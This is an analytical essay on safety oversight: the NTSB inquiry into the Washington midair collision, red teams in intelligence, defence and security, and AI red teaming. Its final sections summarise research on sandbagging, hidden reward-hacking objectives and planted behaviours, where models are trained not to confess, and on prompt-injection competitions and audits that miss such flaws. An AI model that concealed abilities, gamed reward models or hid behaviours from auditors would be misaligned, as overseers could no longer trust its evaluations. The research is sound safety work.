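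The board's chair, Homendy (2026), gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, with 12 aircraft in all about 90 seconds before the collision. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said that he could see the jet and would keep clear of it, although the jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in darkness. The controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a radio button at that moment, which blocked the instruction.

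Evidence of the danger had been accumulating for more than a decade:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, and a group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4 | The FAA left the route in place, and controllers recalled getting no explanation |
| The controllers asked for the area to be marked as a "hotspot" on helicopter charts | The FAA refused because hotspots are for movements on the ground |
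| Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes from February 2020 to October 2024 | The FAA did not identify the risk of a collision |
| Helicopters and airplanes came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month, on average, from October 2021 to December 2024 | The programme that pools airline safety data had access to these records but did not monitor them |
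| An automated system produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision |

Aircraft can pass a mile apart quite safely, so some of these numbers sound worse than they are. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*, for example, described the more than 15,000 encounters in the fourth row as near misses. Without comparable counts from other airports, it is hard to say whether 390 a month should have stood out. The controllers' proposals are stronger evidence, because the controllers singled out the place before the collision happened there.

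Homendy's analysis suggests several reasons why the FAA did not act. It had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not easily compare airports or years. Its reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter could fly dangerously close to a jet without breaking one. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off collision alarms in airliners, because nobody told them, an example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. Controllers had also grown used to the traffic and talked of "making it work", and each evening without an accident made the arrangement seem more normal.

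The Army and the FAA had different problems with safety reporting. Investigators found little fear of punishment in the Army's helicopter units, yet the brigade's pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions for its safety manager to analyse. Until shortly before the accident, he was the only full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The tower's controllers filed about 40 confidential safety reports a year and said they felt comfortable doing so, but managers above them resisted their suggestions. Other FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired.

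The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route near a runway approach, and its failures to review routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations. Homendy told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information to investigators, even after agreeing to do so. The FAA also runs the air traffic control system that it regulates, and the office that has overseen that work since 2004 is part of the FAA.

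### After the investigation

In March 2025, before finishing its final report, the board issued two urgent recommendations about Route 4, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The board published the final report in February 2026, narrowly missing the twelve-month target that Annex 13 recommends where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). In letters sent that month, the NTSB (2026) directed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army.

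In September 2026 the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). The main dispute is about ADS-B In, equipment that receives signals broadcast by nearby aircraft and shows the crew where those aircraft are. The jet's older system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, without indicating where to look. In the board's simulation, ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and given the helicopter's direction and distance.

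The board had recommended wider use of this equipment for years. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the board that existing requirements were adequate. At the board's hearing in summer 2025, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position. More than a year later, the FAA had not told the board whether it would propose such a rule.

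The FAA did close part of Route 4, and it also cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* reports that in May 2026 the FAA said controllers near congested airports could no longer rely on pilots to keep helicopters and airplanes apart by sight. This addresses the immediate danger more directly than ADS-B In, which would take years to install across a fleet. The FAA therefore did act despite refusing one recommendation, and the board grades responses to its own proposals. But a third is a high proportion of unacceptable responses after an accident that killed 67 people and that the board traced largely to unheeded advice.

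Congress commissioned a separate review from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Aviation Safety in the National Capital Region*, published on 18 November 2026, makes 25 recommendations. The accompanying news release, *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, says that the FAA and the Army had not adequately identified or addressed long-standing weaknesses before the collision, and that some of the hazards remain. The committee wants Congress to require a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before allowing more flights. The committee drew on the NTSB's investigation, so its agreement with the board is not entirely independent confirmation.

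Less than a week later, it emerged that the Army wanted to resume helicopter training near the airport. The FAA had suspended these flights in May 2025, after another Army helicopter came so close that two airliners had to abort their landings. AVweb's *Army Looks to Resume Helicopter Training Near Reagan National* reported that the FAA had not yet given permission, and that congressional leaders had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In but had not settled the rules for military aircraft. If Congress passes the requirement, the board will have secured it by persuading legislators to overrule the regulator.

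### Did these institutions make their industries safer?

Accident investigators and inspectors in these fields are often said to succeed because they have legal access to evidence, protect people who report problems, publish what they find and track whether anyone fixes it. In fact, none of the four institutions clearly has all of these features:

| | Access to evidence | Protection for people who report | Publication | Follow-up |
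|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Legal power to enter sites and demand records | Limits on releasing recordings and on using its reports in lawsuits | Full reports and supporting evidence | Public grades, but no power to compel |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Whatever people volunteer | Anonymity and a waiver of most penalties | Anonymous reports | Alerts, but no power to compel |
| SUBSAFE | The Navy's authority over its yards and contractors | Not a central feature | Little | No certification without the required evidence |
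| INPO | Members agree to inspections | Confidential reports and ratings | Very little | Repeat inspections, peer pressure and insurance |

SUBSAFE and INPO publish little, yet their industries have good safety records, so publication cannot be essential everywhere. It may matter most to the NTSB, which has no other way to put pressure on a regulator, whereas SUBSAFE can keep a submarine in port. Secrecy does mean that outsiders have to take much of the good record on trust.

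Commercial aviation has clearly become much safer, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from independent investigation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight anywhere in the world fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. The risk fell by about half each decade, with no obvious sudden drop when any one institution appeared. Jet engines, navigation, simulators and weather forecasts also improved throughout the period. Countries where Annex 13 applies have very different accident rates, so adopting its rules is not enough to ensure a low one. The statistical studies of airline learning cannot show the effect of investigation either, because they did not measure the quality of investigations.

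Investigators deserve some of the credit for safety gains from technology, because they help to decide which technology airlines install. After the TWA crash in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and crashes into terrain became much rarer. In 1985 a microburst, a sudden violent downdraught, brought down a Delta airliner at Dallas. The investigation contributed to better training and wind-shear detectors, and the last fatal microburst crash of an American airliner was in 1994. These cases are more convincing than the overall trend because in each, investigators identified a particular cause, the industry adopted a remedy for it, and accidents of that kind declined.

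The Washington collision shows this model's greatest weakness, which is that the NTSB does most of its work after people have died. Aviation had protected reporting, plenty of data and an independent investigator with legal powers, but before the collision, the controllers who wanted to move Route 4 had nobody outside the FAA who could demand an answer. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to NTSB recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. Extending that duty to serious warnings from front-line staff would add little work, and is worth considering in proposals to investigate AI incidents on the same model.

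## Red teams in intelligence, defence and security

The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 were disputing their own superiors' judgement, and nobody had a duty to answer them. Some intelligence agencies and armed forces have tried to solve this problem by appointing people to disagree. Other government bodies appoint people to stage mock attacks, such as carrying a fake bomb through an airport checkpoint or assaulting a nuclear plant with laser guns. The evidence on both kinds of red team consists of case histories, many of them partly secret.

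### A standing critic in Israeli intelligence

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had plenty of information about their preparations but had judged war unlikely. After the official inquiry, military intelligence set up a small department, usually known in English as the Devil's Advocate Unit, to challenge its own assessments. Its head reports to the chief of military intelligence, not to the head of the research division whose work the unit criticises.

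In at least one case the unit was right but did not change the outcome. In 2006 a missile fired by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, hit an Israeli warship and killed four people. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, the devil's advocate had argued from existing reports that Hezbollah had Iranian missiles of this kind, but naval intelligence disagreed, so the crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system.

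By September 2023 Israel's leaders widely believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want a war. *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, a Times of Israel article relaying a Channel 12 report, describes four attempts by the unit's head to change their minds. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and at a debate before the chief of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was growing closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. On 7 October Hamas attacked, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages.

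This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had good reason to show that he had given a warning. But the notes had dates and many recipients, so inventing the claim would have been risky. The published passages do not say when, where or how Hamas would attack. A commander who believed them might have raised the alert level, but would not have known to expect thousands of gunmen to break through the border fence.

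A more concrete warning was no more effective. Around the same time, a sergeant in Unit 8200, another part of military intelligence, emailed senior intelligence officers that a Hamas attack plan was no longer only on paper. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

Bar (2024), in *7 October*, argues that the Devil's Advocate Unit had lost its relevance by the time of the Hamas attack, after cuts to its staff and to the rank of its commander. A history of the unit, reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, finds that its influence depended on how far the chief of military intelligence trusted its head, and that shock tactics damaged its relations with the analysts it needed to persuade. The historians judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete and expose their assumptions, rather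 than by whether its own assessments prove correct. That is reasonable, since a critic who is wrong can still improve an assessment. But by that standard, the unit's work in September 2023 could count as a success even though the attack came the next month.

Leaders also had some reason to discount the unit, whose head said in 2008 that its contrary view had not often been right. Even so, a warning that is usually wrong can be worth acting on. If one contrary warning in 20 is correct and a precaution would prevent half the harm, the precaution is worthwhile, on average, when the possible loss is more than 40 times its cost, because 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/40. Putting extra troops on a border for a few weeks could easily meet that test, though less easily if the unit issued such a warning every month.

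American officials also failed to foresee the 1973 war. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted analysis to include "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) traces what happened to the idea. Managers objected that people playing a role drift towards extreme positions, and one asked what policymakers should do with a dissent that the agencies had no basis for accepting. The staff who interviewed the managers noticed that they most readily accepted the options least likely to have any real effect. In 1975 Colby received a compromise under which a senior officer would argue against the most consequential estimates. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

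### Critics with a bias of their own

In 1976 Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside experts to compete with the government's analysts in assessing Soviet nuclear forces. Two teams examined Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, and Marchio reports that they worked constructively and without publicity. A third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives, a much broader subject. The name "Team B" now usually refers to Pipes's team.

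Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that American analysts had missed this by assuming the Soviets thought like Americans. Someone leaked the findings to the press after that year's presidential election. Opponents of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, used the findings to argue for more weapons.

Several of Team B's claims were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might exist unnoticed. This reasoning is almost impossible to disprove, because finding nothing counts as support. Foreign intentions were even harder to check. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes the related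 fear of a Soviet first strike, arguing that the outcome would have been so uncertain that even a theoretical ability to launch one would probably have brought no political gain.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing faults in American analysis, including mirror-imaging and considering each weapons programme in isolation. Earlier official estimates had been wrong, including one that put Soviet military spending at about half its true level. Soviet military doctrine was also more offensive than many Americans supposed. But Team B tended to confuse planning to win a war if one came with wanting one.

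Its members sincerely disagreed with the official view, as critics should according to laboratory research on dissent, but they all disagreed in the same direction. Nearly all of them had argued for years that the United States was underestimating the Soviet threat, so they shared a blind spot that adding more members would not fix. Bush concluded that the process "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy". An organisation that appoints outside critics can guard against this by choosing people who disagree with one another as well as with the official view, and by letting the analysts answer in the same document.

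### A war game that started again

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise involving about 13,500 people, to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing forces of an imaginary state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, and when the American side issued an ultimatum, he struck first with missiles and small boats. By the usual count he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

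The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They then told Van Riper to leave some air defences exposed and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command of the opposing forces part-way through and complained that the organisers had scripted the result.

The organisers had reasonable grounds for the restart. Thousands of real troops were available for a limited time, and ending the exercise after the opening attack would have left most of the new methods untested. Defenders of the restart also said that the simulation had put the ships unrealistically close to shore and understated their defences. These arguments do not justify the later restrictions. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own report that it had eventually constrained the opposing side so much that the ending was scripted.

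The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, called the exercise "more demonstration than experiment" in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board had understood that the organisers would record when and why they limited the red team, and what follow-up each limit required. That would have been a good compromise, because the organisers could have kept the exercise on schedule without treating the American victory as evidence that the new methods worked.

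### Through the checkpoint

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the FAA formed a red team to test airport security in secret. Bogdan Dzakovic, who helped lead it, told the 9/11 Commission that in 1998 the team had got through security up to 90% of the time. He said that the FAA had discouraged written reports and had not sent the team back to check whether airports had improved. A federal investigation concluded in 2003 that the FAA had mismanaged the programme so badly that it endangered the public, but it did not establish that officials had deliberately suppressed the findings.

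The FAA might not have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001 even if it had listened to its red team. The red team had proved that screening was weak, but it had not predicted how someone would exploit that weakness. The hijackers appear to have used short knives, which the rules then allowed on board, so screeners who caught every fake bomb and gun might still have let the hijackers through.

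Other testers found similar weaknesses before and after 2001:

| Date | Testers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | FAA agents | Screeners missed 13% of dangerous test objects |
| 1987 | FAA agents | Screeners missed 20% |
| 1998–99 | Inspector general of the Department of Transportation | Testers reached secure areas of airports in 68% of attempts |
| 2015 (leaked) | Inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security | Testers got mock weapons or explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts |
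| 2017 (press reports) | Inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security | Testers got through about 80% of the time |

The tests differed too much for the table to show a trend. The 2015 tests had 67 failures in 70 attempts, a rate of 96%, which chance alone cannot explain. If the attempts were independent, a standard calculation gives an underlying failure rate between about 88% and 99%. It is harder to establish whether the testers resembled real attackers. John Pistole, a former head of the Transportation Security Administration, complained that they knew its procedures in more detail than any terrorist would. That matters when estimating the danger to passengers, but it does not excuse searches that miss the items they are meant to find.

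After the 2015 leak, the Secretary of Homeland Security reassigned the agency's acting head and ordered retraining for screeners. If press reports from 2017 are right, testers were still succeeding in most attempts that year. This is not very surprising, because retraining is among the weaker fixes in the ranking hospitals use.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have less freedom to ignore a red team. Their regulator, the NRC, began regular mock attacks in 1991. A small force tries to get past the guards and reach enough equipment to cause a meltdown, using weapons that fire laser beams. By about 2000, these exercises had revealed significant weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants, even though each plant knew the date months ahead. The NRC cancelled the programme in 1998, but soon restored it after its staff's objections became public.

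In 2005 Congress made mock attacks on nuclear power plants compulsory at least once every three years. If the attackers succeed, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stay until the plant has at least a temporary remedy, such as extra guards. Attackers have succeeded in only a small minority of exercises since then, which suggests that plants have become harder to attack. The NRC also ordered more guards and barriers after September 2001, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the exercises alone.

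A successful defence in a mock attack on a nuclear plant shows only that the guards could stop the attack the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose to simulate. The agency limits the attackers' numbers and weapons to what it thinks a private company can reasonably be expected to resist. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded about half the plants. Congress later told the NRC to reduce such conflicts of interest.

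Guards can also prepare for the test rather than for a real attack. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee overseen by the Department of Energy, investigators found that guards had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks before a 2003 exercise. In 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outside of the building that holds Y-12's highly enriched uranium.

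### What a red team needs

Micah Zenko, an American security researcher, interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team* (2015). His advice largely agrees with the Defense Science Board's. A red team needs a powerful sponsor who wants it to succeed, and members with skill, imagination and tact. It needs enough independence to criticise freely and enough contact with the people it criticises to understand their work. Its findings must reach someone who has the power to act on them and is willing to do so.

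The board warns that a red team too close to the organisation begins to guess what its sponsor wants, while one too far away becomes "just another sideline critic". Several board members had served on red teams and had rarely received a clear statement of their objective. A red team that starts late has to criticise a project on which people have staked money and careers, but one that starts early can kill a promising idea if it is too harsh. Zenko adds that an organisation can overdo red teaming, because constant challenge is exhausting and disruptive.

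The board's best example is a US Navy programme that has looked for ways to find and attack the Navy's own missile submarines since the early 1970s. The team had stable funding and full access to technical details. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes. The team could also settle many of its arguments with physics and engineering, an advantage that Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit lacked.

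These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from experienced people's recollections. Neither Zenko nor the board compared a representative set of red teams that met the conditions with a set that did not. Influence is also easy to confuse with success. The board reports that an Air Force red team counted it as a success when its data changed a development plan, and by that measure Team B was very successful. Jasper Welch, a member of the board's task force, had advised Team B.

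### Which is harder to dismiss?

A red team that carries a fake bomb through a checkpoint seems harder to dismiss than one that disputes a judgement. Whoever runs the checkpoint can say the test was unfair, but cannot deny that the object got through. A leader who hears that Hamas may attack can weigh the argument, reject it in good faith and not know for weeks whether that was a mistake. Millennium Challenge fell between these cases, because Van Riper sank the ships only in a simulation, which his critics could blame for the result.

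Different red teams challenged the American missile defence programme. One used small groups of young officers and civilian engineers, who had no secret information and tried to build devices that would defeat the defences. They succeeded several times, and some of their devices worked in flight tests, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether this had much effect on the programme.

By contrast, the board thought that a 1998 commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld had perhaps the greatest effect of any outside red team on how officials managed missile defence. The commission reviewed the same data as the intelligence agencies, without building anything, and reached a more alarming conclusion about foreign missiles. Congress had created the commission, so it had an audience that a few young engineers did not. Its conclusion also strengthened the case for missile defence, whereas a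 cheap device that defeats the system weakens it. By 2003 the board was advising Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, which gave it a reason to judge his commission generously.

On this evidence, organisations do not always find a demonstrated attack harder to ignore than a disputed judgement, even though it is harder to refute. The FAA had demonstrations for years and fixed too little. The nuclear exercises differ because a regulator requires the plant to respond before the inspectors leave. A demonstration probably makes such a rule easier to enforce, because inspectors can repeat the attack to see whether the remedy works.

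A team that disputes a judgement can gain some of this advantage by saying what it expects to see if it is right. Marchio describes a 1982 review panel in American intelligence that suggested devil's advocates list early indicators for their alternative view. Israel's devil's advocate could have listed the changes in Hamas's training or communications that would precede an attack. If both sides had agreed to look for those changes, the sergeant's evidence could have counted as a result instead of another claim to dispute.

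### Why there is no success rate

These cases don't show how often red teams succeed, because people remember red teams when a disaster or scandal follows. The warnings of September 2023 became famous after 7 October. If the unit gave similar warnings in years when nothing happened, few people outside Israeli intelligence would have heard of them. Successes are even easier to miss, since a navy that fixes a submarine's weakness has good reason to keep it secret.

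An intelligence agency could estimate how often its red team's contrary assessments are correct by recording each one when the team makes it, with a probability and a deadline, and scoring them all later. Warnings that leaders acted on would still be hard to score. If Israel had reinforced the border in September 2023 and Hamas had called off the attack, the devil's advocate's prediction would have been recorded as a false alarm.

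## Red teaming of AI models

AI researchers can attack the same model thousands of times, and they can deliberately train a flaw into a model to see whether testers find it. Nobody can rerun September 2023 in the same way to find out how often Israel's devil's advocate would have been right. AI red teaming is still limited, because nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model should never do and some models can detect when they are being tested.

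In AI, "red teaming" covers several activities. Developers ask experts in fields such as medicine or national security to look for dangerous answers there. They invite the public to attack models for prizes, and they use software, often another AI model, to write attacks and score the results. Investigators also carry out alignment auditing, a search for hidden tendencies, such as favouring one country's interests or concealing an ability, which a model may show only in certain situations. Like a red team's attack on a belief, this tests the developer's belief that the model has no such tendency.

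### Early exercises and "security theater"

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 American crowdworkers try to make AI assistants built by Anthropic say harmful things, and published 38,961 of the attacks. The models came in three sizes with different safety measures, and the workers did not know which one they were attacking. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. The most resistant models produced several draft answers and discarded the more harmful ones, but they tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

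The exercise also showed how hard it is to say what counts as a successful attack. Three reviewers each re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

Coverage was uneven too. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by submitting small variations on one question. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff had already found kinds of attack that worked but do not appear in the published data.

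Red teaming had become part of American policy by 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned it eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicised exercises, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed the research. It found no agreement on what a red team should test, who should belong to it or what it should disclose. Organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases. Testers short of time sometimes kept returning to the risk that was easiest to demonstrate.

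Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people more than it protects them. They proposed questions for organisers, such as which version of the model the team will test, who will fix what it finds, and how anyone will check the fix. They criticised what companies and officials claim for red teaming, but did not show that the testing itself is useless. They also acknowledged that companies may do more in private than they disclose.

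### Red teams inside companies

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that many weaknesses lie in the software around a model. In one video-processing service, the weak point was an outdated piece of ordinary software. The developers updated it and isolated it from the network. Automated tools let the team try far more attacks than people could by hand, but people still decide which risks matter and make judgments such as how a chatbot should answer someone in distress.

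Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This gives the testers some distance from the product, but it leaves the fixes to people who also have to ship the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, in which the red team tests the product again after each round of fixes, partly because a fix can introduce a new risk. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw their lessons from wide experience, but they do not report what share of the flaws the red team caught or how many the product teams fixed.

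Testers elsewhere have described much less support. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI for companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software. Managers resist serious findings at that stage because fixing the problems requires expensive rework. One tester's team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors, and the defenders, known as the blue team, had no way to fix the weakness. Senior managers ordered the attacks to stop, and the tester said, "They want the blue team to win."

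Ren and colleagues also describe inertia and mediocrity. Inertia affected testers who worked closely with the developers. Because these testers knew how the model had been trained, they tended to look for flaws in places the developers had already defended. Mediocrity meant doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One expert had to check whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after only the worst.

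Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and more than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year. But the accounts are believable, because Millennium Challenge's organisers also restricted a red team that was winning. The testers often had little standing in their organisations, as on one government project where six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

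Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that companies concentrate on the model and neglect the system and organisation around it. They want red teams to start when someone proposes a project, by asking whether it needs AI, and to continue until the company retires the system. They also want companies to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has not caused a new problem. Starting earlier should reduce the resistance that Ren and colleagues describe, but it would help less with a manager who wants the defenders to win.

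### Public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI held a public competition to attack AI agents, models that can use tools to make purchases or retrieve records, for example. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

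The follow-up *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 41 scenarios. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be

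1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and in some scenarios nobody defeated a particular model. The reported success rate also depends on which attempts the organisers count. The 8,648 successes in the follow-up were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of those that participants chose to submit for judging.

Neither rate predicts what will happen in ordinary use. Participants had an easier task than most real attackers because they knew more about what each agent was doing, but a harder one in that they could not adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant pace until the competition ended, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find.

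Zou and colleagues found that an attack developed against one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The models' failures therefore have common causes, which makes using one model to check another less reliable.

Gray Swan now holds these competitions regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection has also entered Beam in a three-week contest it co-sponsors, in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use.

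### A search for a planted objective

A competition counts only the weaknesses that people find. To count the ones they miss, somebody has to know in advance what the weaknesses are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a hidden objective into a model at Anthropic and asked teams to find it.

Developers often train an assistant using a second model, called a reward model, that scores its answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on documents describing all 52, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It therefore seemed to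 have learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this made the answer worse for the user. The researchers then trained it not to admit to this objective.

Four teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. They did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. They analysed patterns of activity inside the model, tested its behaviour and read the data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

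The researchers had planted the objective, so they knew that any team that did not find it had missed something. Enough such games would show how often auditors detect a planted objective, and readers of an ordinary report that found no problems usually lack such a detection rate. Organisers can also give auditors different tools and see which ones help.

This game was too small to provide that number. Three successes in four are compatible with a success rate between about 19% and 99%, and the only evidence suggesting that access matters is one team's failure. The training data also included documents about the mistakes the model exploited, and an accidental flaw might not leave such a clue. The game also could not show how often the teams would have reported a flaw in a sound model, because its only model was flawed.

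### Decoys and larger tests

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models for auditors to examine, including sound ones as decoys. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team had trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. It also gave the models odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors.

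After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that badly about 19% of the time, so the result does not prove that the methods were worse than guessing, but it gives no reason to rely on them. The auditors then spent another 80 hours with permission to train the models further, and classified two of the five correctly.

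The auditors could not reliably detect sandbagging, but the researchers found that training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer may therefore be able to measure a model's real ability without knowing whether the model was concealing it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to correct than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

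People cannot repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead to investigate 56 models in *AuditBench*. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the model not to confess. For each set of tools, the agent investigated every model 16 times and then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

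With ordinary conversation alone, one of the agent's guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied inputs, raised this to 58.0%. Other tools made the agent worse. One meant to make models more honest cut its success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have and the agent pursued them. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped with some models but did less well overall than the best tools that did not need such access. The successful teams in the study by Marks and colleagues were people and could also read the training data, so these results do not contradict that study.

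Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 51.3% to 22.2%, depending on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw a naturally occurring one would resemble, so an auditor's score on one kind cannot serve as a general detection rate. The scoring was also lenient, because the agent had ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones. The test included no sound models, so it cannot measure how often an auditor would report a flaw that wasn't there. A better test would combine this one's scale with Taylor and colleagues' decoys.

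### Missing specifications, partial fixes and new models

The engineers who checked Hubble's mirror had a required shape to compare it with. AI developers have no complete specification of how a general-purpose model should behave, which is one reason Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers disagreed about what counted as a failure. For a narrower task, developers can write precise rules, such as never showing one patient's records to another, and software can then check many of the results, as it did in the follow-up competition. AI red teaming is most like red teaming in other kinds of engineering when the organisation can state such a rule. However, a list of rules can also narrow the search too much, as it did for the expert with the list of sensitive terms.

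Fixes are also less dependable for AI models. Updating the component in Microsoft's video service removed a known weakness for every user. Developers often try to fix a model by training it on examples of better behaviour, but the model may learn to handle those examples while keeping the underlying tendency. Sheshadri and colleagues produced this result on purpose by training models not to confess to planted behaviours. The models confessed much less often but still showed the behaviours. A developer who trains a model only on the failures its red team reported could produce the same result by accident.

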